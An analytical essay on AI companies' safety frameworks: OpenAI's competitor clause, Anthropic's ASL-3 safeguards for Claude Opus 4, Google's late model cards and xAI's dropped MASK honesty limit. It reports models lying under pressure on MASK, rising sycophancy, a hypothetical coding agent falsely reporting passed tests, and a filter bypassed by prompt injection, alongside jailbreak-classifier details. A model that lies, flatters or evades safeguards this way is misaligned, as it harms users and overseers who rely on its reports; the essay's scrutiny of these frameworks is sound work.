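OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its day-to-day work. That is largely right for decisions about whether a model could be released. The old framework already allowed the release of models rated medium, though Coggins and colleagues criticize the new one for encouraging it. OpenAI released o1, for example, with medium ratings for persuasion and for biological and chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that the lower levels could be called non-functional. However, outsiders lost an early warning, since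 they could see from a published move from low to medium that a model was getting closer to the limit.

OpenAI also changed the remaining thresholds, though not all in the same direction. In 2023, a model counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop any new biological or chemical threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as a sign that worse threats would follow. In 2025, a new threat counted only if it was highly dangerous, and it placed the model at Critical instead of High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. A model originally had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but under the new version it had to do so only in many well-protected critical systems. Astra met the new threshold in 2026.

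OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it judged that the risks did not meet the new definition of severe harm. Under the first framework, a model would have been rated critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, on bans on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of covert influence campaigns. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem and doubted that it would stay one. Fortune (2025) notes that persuasive ability is not necessarily dangerous, citing research at Cornell and MIT which found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework.

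The testing changes relate most closely to the complaints about time. OpenAI wrote that it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Because the advisory group may clear a model on automated test results alone, a release can comply fully after a few days of testing. OpenAI kept the expert-led "deep dives" but did not say how often it would do them.

OpenAI also dropped its plan for regular emergency drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. The drills were meant partly to test how the company's decisions would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture", which would have been useful after GPT-4o.

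### The competitor clause

The new framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
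- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework adds that it must share information to support this claim.

Suppose a rival, Company B, releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI has a similar model but limits advanced laboratory answers to customers whose identity it has checked, and it wants to drop the check.

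OpenAI first has to confirm what B has done. It would need to run its own biology tests on B's model and try to get past B's safeguards, since a news story or a high benchmark score would not be rigorous confirmation.

It then has to estimate the effect on overall risk. Say 1,000 people a year want help with a weapon, and each tries both companies. B stops 600 of them, so 400 get help whatever OpenAI does. With the identity check, OpenAI stops 99% of the people who try, so six of the 600 get through. Without it, OpenAI stops 90%, and 60 get through. Dropping the check raises the number who get help from 406 to 460, about 13%. If B had never released its model, dropping the check would have raised the number from 10 to 100.

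OpenAI must decide whether 54 more people is a "meaningful" increase, and it has not said what number would be. If it decides that the increase is acceptable, it announces the change and publishes evidence that it still stops more people than B. OpenAI can easily show this, because it stops 90% of people and B stops 60%. If OpenAI's safeguards fell to 61%, they would still be more protective than B's, but 634 people would get help.

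The main objection to the clause is that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone else. Coggins and colleagues see it as support for the view that AI developers will race to the bottom on safety unless governments regulate them. OpenAI replies that its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's, a condition it says it included to avoid such a race. That condition prevents OpenAI from matching the worst company, but it could still lower its safeguards to just above that level. The main protection is the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

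The problem would grow if many companies had such a clause, and Anthropic has had one too. Each company could lower its safeguards a little and measure the added risk against a level that the previous company had already raised. In the two-company race described earlier, a competitor clause doesn't excuse the company that ships first, but it makes it easier for the other to follow.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's clause, which is that if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, strict safeguards at one company mostly inconvenience legitimate scientists. If B stopped only 50 of the 1,000 people, dropping OpenAI's identity check would add about five to the 950 who already had help. The clause is easiest to defend when the rival is extremely careless, so the worst behaviour in the industry gives OpenAI the most freedom. Adjusting safeguards openly under stated conditions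 is still better than quietly ignoring or rewriting the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause by December 2026. It promised to acknowledge any use publicly, so the lack of an announcement is reasonable evidence that it had not used the clause. OpenAI was adding safeguards when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. These included new monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models needed to run.

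Competitors' models can influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The clause's four conditions don't apply to that judgement, and OpenAI has not promised to announce when a competitor's model has changed the outcome.

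## Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections against theft and weapons-related misuse that it had not required for any earlier model. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described this as the first real test of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic largely kept its promises, but it narrowed one of them eight days before the release.

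### A rule for doubtful cases

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds a deployment standard, meant to stop people misusing the model, and a security standard, meant to stop them stealing its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

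The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic considers a person with an undergraduate science degree, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, and compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

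Anthropic had promised to apply ASL-3 unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so inconclusive results lead to stronger safeguards. Wishful thinking could still affect the outcome, because the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the evidence is good enough. If they decide to go ahead, they must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, but neither body has to approve the release.

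If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it had promised to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It had also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Under this last commitment, which Anthropic has since dropped, starting security work late could have seriously delayed its next models.

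### What the tests showed

Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure how much a model could help a novice draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had eight to ten people each. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

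This design isolates the help the model adds, but the groups were small. In a group of eight, one person who scores 80 points higher than expected raises the average by ten. A written plan is also weak evidence of whether its author could do the laboratory work.

Anthropic also tested the models on long virology tasks and questions about biological weapons, and had experts probe them directly. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that the experts saw "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in some steps in acquiring a weapon. But both Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 was about as good as Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February.

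Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) emphasizes the worrying results more. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.

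These results did not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have cited the critical errors as a reason to keep the lighter safeguards. Instead, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it continued testing. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, left open the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy also required it to rule out the need for ASL-4, which it did. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because it judged that the model's gains did not bring it near the threshold.

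Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the tests supported Anthropic's decision. The evidence was still inconclusive in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but its results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

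### Making misuse harder

Anthropic expected a novice to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get a model to answer questions across a forbidden subject. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

The main new defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Staff first described which uses were prohibited, which were acceptable but close to weapons work, and which were clearly harmless. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

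Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful methods and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It offers between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemption from some of the blocking.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which the company had tested earlier classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. The four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Their answers scored lower for detail than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions.

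Anthropic warned that the classifiers it planned to deploy might be easier to bypass because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. In an automated test on attacks collected from its bounty programme, however, the new system blocked 98.3% and an older one blocked 93.1%, so the new system let through about a quarter as many.

Whether the safeguards were sufficient depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own standard. It had promised to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their abilities, but had set no numerical threshold. It took this to mean identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible, but thought the burden of guarding against every route would outweigh the benefit. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be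 available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Suppose a would-be attacker wants help on 60 days spread over several months. If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, they would get help on only about six, which would seriously disrupt the project. But a patient attacker could save up dozens of questions and ask them all on one of those six days. Anthropic left short interactions out of its main analysis because it thought sustained advice was far more useful to a novice, though it admitted it was unsure how likely the quicker route was.

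### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic described the extra computing needed for the classifiers only as "moderate". It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5–10% range it had expected ASL-3 to require. The figure covers Anthropic's whole security effort, so it does not show how many people the company added for ASL-3.

The best figures on refused requests come from an experiment in which Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions blocked in a graduate-level biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Biologists would notice refusals at that rate, but most customers never ask such questions, and Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of requests.

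Anthropic later judged that it had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Early preparation helped. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not tests had shown a need for them, so the safeguards were in place when Opus 4 was ready. A framework is supposed to work this way, but as a result the case gives little evidence of what Anthropic would have done if keeping its promise had required a six-month delay.

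### Narrowing the security standard

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

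The standard covers criminals, terrorists, activists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. Both before and after 14 May, it excluded state programmes that target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The 14 May change was in a footnote about insiders, which Anthropic had worded more broadly in version 2.1.

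| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk that Anthropic would mitigate** | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| **Insiders outside the standard** | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The word covers anyone inside the company who has continuing access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. An employee with neither kind of access does not count, even if they are a skilled hacker. Anthropic did not say in the policy how many employees meet the definition.

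Critics charged that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. They also pointed out that outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic doesn't have to protect against an employee with access, it may be less well protected against a criminal using that employee's password.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The policy also required ASL-3 security for a model able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but Anthropic said that threshold was mainly about the model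 sabotaging the company from inside, which does not depend on theft.

The argument about biology is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but weaker if the thief publishes them, because anyone could then run the model and Anthropic could not fix the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought publication was unlikely, partly because its security controls made theft difficult.

The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic's reasons concerned the danger and did not mention rivals, as one would expect if it had learned something new about the risk. But it cited no new test or incident, and it had issued the previous version only six weeks earlier. It loosened the rule just as the rule began to apply to a model, when missing the security standard could have forced a pause in training. Time inconsistency would produce the same pattern. This does not prove that Anthropic was failing the older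 standard. To establish that, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and which controls were working that day.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a later critique, argues that the company falls short even of the narrower version. That version still includes protection against corporate espionage teams, which the critique takes to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to use equivalent security controls, but it would be unusually difficult to stop a company that hosts the weights from stealing them.

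### Earlier lapses and a missing definition

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reported two lapses besides the late evaluations and missing techniques described earlier. It had replaced its planned autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish the promised safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the model.

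Version 2.0 dropped that fixed margin, along with the requirement for tests specified in advance. Anthropic would now make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. The new version also described what ASL-3 safeguards should achieve instead of listing particular measures. Anthropic had practical reasons for no longer specifying tests in advance, since its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than an argument, and the looser wording later let Anthropic decide what "robust" meant.

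Another dispute concerned ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), objected that the company had released Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. One was a model's ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state weapons programme. Lovely answered that Anthropic had also promised to specify the tests that would give warning of such a model before training an ASL-3 model.

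Lovely was right that Anthropic had not delivered everything it originally promised. It had also left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. But it did not break the policy in force in May, because it had dropped the promise in version 2.1, seven weeks before the release. In the changelog, Anthropic explained the removal by saying that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. The shorter summary on its website left out the removal and mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

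An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the company could not simply change the policy at any time. The board had to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, which lets the chief executive approve changes, but Anthropic still revised its policy twice in the eight weeks before Opus 4.

### Without the policy

Anthropic might have protected Opus 4 even without its framework. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and an attack traced to Claude could ruin the company. Anthropic also says that some other developers have since adopted similar classifiers, which suggests that the idea would have spread. But most of those developers had frameworks of their own, so their example does not show what happens without one.

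The policy probably did bring the safeguards forward. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 that included real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, vetted access and a rapid response to jailbreaks. All four were in place seven months later, before Anthropic had established that any model needed them. Probably few product teams would accept extra computing costs and inconvenience to biologists over an unproven danger unless the company had already told them that a launch might depend on it. Anthropic also credits the need to comply with ASL-3 for its increasingly accurate classifiers. This is the company's account of its own policy, but it appeared alongside an unusually frank list of the policy's failures.

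Anthropic had working classifiers when it released Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, but it did not apply ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 because its policy did not call for it. This suggests that the policy's threshold, more than a general wish to be careful, determined which model got the stronger safeguards. The evidence is imperfect, since a careful company with no written policy might also have put its strongest safeguards on its most capable model.

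Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic did not use this clause for Opus 4. Without the policy, it would most likely have released the model at about the same time with ordinary refusal training, and added classifiers after a serious jailbreak or a competitor's adoption of them made them harder to put off.

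## Google and xAI: disputes over whether a release fell under the rule

When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, it treated the model as if it had. The disputes over Google and xAI in 2025 and 2026 were about whether a promise or a rule applied to a release. Critics thought one did for several releases, and the companies either disagreed or didn't address the point.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

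Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had evaluated the model before releasing it, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune (2025) found still no card. Google published one in mid-April, almost a month after the release. On 28 April Google added that outside testers had taken part but didn't name them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

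Google had made the promises at issue to governments. In July 2023 it told the White House it would publish reports on its significant new models, including their safety tests. In Seoul it promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models. Neither promise came with a deadline.

Google defended the delay by saying that the March release was experimental and that a model card would follow once the model was generally available. A company that is still changing a model has some reason to wait before writing a final report, but the public was already using this one, and labelling it experimental would not stop someone from seeking its help with a weapon. The Seoul commitments make no exception for experimental releases. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, it could have published a short summary that day.

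In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its international promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to set a timetable for publishing future safety evaluations. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also said the institute received the model only after the public release, so the institute's findings can't have influenced the decision to launch.

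PauseAI argued that the late report violated the "spirit" of Google's promise to assess risks before deployment. That charge is fairly weak, since assessing a model and publishing the assessment are different things, and Google said it had done the first on time. PauseAI also argued that Google broke an explicit promise by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. This charge is much harder to answer. Google did not explain until five months after the launch.

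Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had also published late, releasing Deep Research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, weeks before its system card. A company that sees rivals publish late without losing customers has less reason to delay a launch until its safety documentation is ready.

### Deep Think and a "material increase in performance"

The next dispute was about Google's own framework. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 puts more effort into difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework committed the company to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

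In ordinary English, a rise from 31% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 is a material increase. The benchmark consists of abstract puzzles, and solving them is poor evidence that a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But the rule only determines whether Google has to test, and the company runs dangerous-capability tests because it can't tell from a puzzle score what else has improved.

Google changed its explanation when questioned. It first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. This was consistent with the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which described Deep Think as an "optional setting" of that model. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*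 that Google corrected its initial statement, and that its position was then that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra safety tests and would share them shortly.

If Google did run those tests, its customers were safer than its first answer suggested, but nobody outside the company could read the results when the product launched. A team with a launch date can also drop voluntary tests without breaking a rule, which it can't do with tests that a framework requires.

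Google's treatment of its other models makes the first answer look weaker. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model that had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels. This is sensible, because if a model is below a danger threshold, a weaker one from the same family probably is too. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to a stronger model, and the new Deep Think was much stronger than the model Google had tested. Google had also given the earlier Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think its own document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

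On 19 February, a week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing and the size of the jump make the inference plausible but don't prove it, since a model can also score much higher when it gets more time to reason. The known facts are the two scores, the dates and Google's statements. Google's first answer was factually wrong if Gallagher is right, and even if Gallagher is not, Google still has to explain why such a large gain was not a "material increase in performance".

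Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who worried about the incentives if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while companies that do nothing get "a free pass". Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 supports this concern, because its critics drew much of their material from its own policy and changelog. They would have had far less material if Anthropic had published as little as Google did about Deep Think.

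Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The third was in force when Google updated Deep Think. The latest, version 3.1, still commits Google DeepMind to detecting dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Google DeepMind was among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

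### xAI's late framework

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened. It was meant for future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on the versions of Grok that xAI was then building. Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. xAI promised an updated version within three months, and xAI repeated the promise in a second draft on 20 February.

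xAI published its finished framework on 20 August, three months later than it had promised and six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In July, while the framework was overdue, the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The Grok 4 model card has the same date as the framework.

xAI's August framework set numerical limits for release, which most developers had avoided (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To address the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, xAI also required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", meaning that a model could lie only in fewer than half of the test's cases.

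xAI left itself some room. It wrote that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that could go to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers.

### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A false statement doesn't count as a lie if the model believes it.

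Suppose a company was fined last year. The tester tells the model to act as the company's press officer and protect its reputation, then asks whether the company was fined. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if it consistently acknowledges the fine when asked neutrally but denies it as press officer. It hasn't lied if it declines to comment as press officer, or if its neutral answers keep changing, because then it has no settled belief to contradict.

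The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, and the honesty score is 100% minus that rate. A model that lies on 490 of the 1,000 questions has a dishonesty rate of 49% and an honesty score of 51%. But that 51% includes evasions and questions on which the model had no consistent view, so a confused model can score better than a well-informed one.

The test is also only loosely connected to losing control of AI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. A model that lies while playing a press officer may be following instructions too readily, which is a different problem from secretly working against its developer. Lying under pressure is still a bad sign in a system people need to trust,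 but a limit of 50% is very generous. xAI's best model, Grok 4, had already met it with a score of 43%.

### The Grok releases

xAI's model cards give the following dishonesty rates.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
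| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% as a single agent, no figure for several agents working together |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Regraded MASK | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Regraded MASK | 1.90% |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 within a week of the framework, with a rate of 71.9%. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggested that safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

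xAI had written no exception for coding models into the rule. It also stated in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, because it can run commands and change files as well as talk. A coding agent that falsely reports that its tests have passed can do real damage.

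xAI could have argued that the benefits of this release outweighed the risk, as the framework allowed. It argued instead that the result didn't matter much for this kind of product. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule. On the plain wording, it did break it. The actual danger was probably small, since the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking that xAI ran.

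The next release, Grok 4 Fast, is in some ways a clearer breach, although Gallagher doesn't mention it. It was a general-purpose model, so xAI couldn't use the excuse about coding. With reasoning switched on, it lied in 47% of cases, just under the limit. Customers could switch reasoning off for faster answers, which raised the rate to 63%.

xAI knew of a cheap way to reduce this. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it reported that a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. It had not included such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the deployed model, even though it had written in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. The card itself is inconsistent on this point, since xAI also wrote there that it had implemented the measure. It recommended that developers who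 cared about truthfulness add the instruction themselves. Even with the instruction, the version without reasoning would have been over the limit. xAI didn't mention the limit in the card, and judged the overall risk to be low.

Grok 4.1 followed in November. Gallagher calls its 49% an honesty rate, but the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists it as a dishonesty rate, which put the model one percentage point under the 50% limit. If 49% had been the honesty rate, Grok 4.1 would have lied in 51% of cases and broken the rule. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a result near 50% by about three points in either direction, so the test could not reliably show that the model was under the limit.

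A score just inside a limit raises the suspicion that the company tuned the model to pass. xAI said that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this had lowered its rate of lying, but it gave no figure from before the training. Training a model to lie less is legitimate, but a developer could train on situations very like those in the test and improve the score without making the model more honest elsewhere. No public evidence shows that xAI did this, and Grok 4.1 still lied more often than Grok 4. If xAI had been determined to pass by any means, it would presumably have added the honesty instruction to Grok 4 Fast two months earlier.

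Grok 4.1 was also more sycophantic than Grok 4, meaning more likely to drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. xAI's framework listed sycophancy as a concern but set no limit for it, so a model could get much worse on this measure and still comply.

The other numerical rule, the one-in-20 limit, also has gaps. xAI uses a filter to catch restricted questions before Grok answers them. The filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct questions about restricted biology, but 20% when the tester disguised them with a prompt injection, which is text designed to override the system's instructions. Grok might still have refused some of the questions that got through, so these figures don't establish a breach of the limit. But xAI never specified whether the limit applied to questions from people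 trying to get around the safeguards, who should be its greatest concern.

### How the limit disappeared

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) reissued its framework to comply with California's SB 53. It kept both numerical limits, so a release like Grok Code Fast 1 might now lead to a fine as well as criticism.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the next model lied in 27% of cases, much less than the 43% it gave for Grok 4. xAI thought this might be because the new model followed instructions better. However, xAI had used a "modified version" of MASK and didn't describe the changes. The 43% was the same figure it had reported in 2025, so readers can't tell whether it had retested Grok 4 on the modified version. xAI gave no rate for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, explaining that the test interfered with the agents' instructions, but its framework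 contained no exemption for systems that were hard to test.

xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June 2026 and removed the MASK limit along with every other numerical threshold. The company now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. Its decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new text is broader in some respects. It follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adds harmful manipulation to the main risks, and makes evaluation a precondition for public release. But nobody outside the company can compare a score with a limit any more.

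Grok 4.5 came out just over a week later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes dishonesty as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result" and reports a rate of 0.67%. The company had changed the grading so that a response no longer counted as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role.

This correction is reasonable, since an actor who plays a murderer hasn't confessed to anything, and the press officer in the earlier example is arguably acting too. But the company didn't publish Grok 4.5's score under the old grading, so the fall from 27% to less than 1% could reflect a more honest model, an easier test or both. Grok 4.6 lied nearly three times as often as Grok 4.5 on the regraded test, though still in only 1.90% of cases.

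xAI seems more likely to have dropped the limit because it no longer thought the number useful, or no longer wanted to be legally bound by it, than to release a model that the old rule was blocking. Grok 4.20 had passed comfortably nearly three months earlier. The company's later claims are harder to check. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework gives no figures for those thresholds. The June framework is xAI's latest. In September the company released Grok 4.7, built on a larger base model, with what SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls its "best-calibrated safeguards to date".

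### A vague trigger or a number

Google's trigger and xAI's limit failed in different ways. "Material increase in performance" has no agreed meaning, so Google could say that the gain from 31% to 85% didn't qualify, and nobody could point to a threshold that the gain had crossed. This is to be expected when a company judges its own model under an unclear rule.

Anyone could compare xAI's model card with its framework and see that the 71.9% rate was over the limit. The company could argue only about whether the rule covered a coding model, a model with reasoning switched off, or several agents working together. Later it changed the test, and then it dropped the limit. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could see each of these moves, but seeing a breach did not stop the release.

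A numerical trigger can also be tied to the wrong measure. If Google had promised to retest whenever an ARC-AGI-2 score rose by ten points, Deep Think would clearly have triggered the rule, but a model that had improved only at virology might not have. Vague wording lets a conscientious company respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a less conscientious one dismiss that danger.

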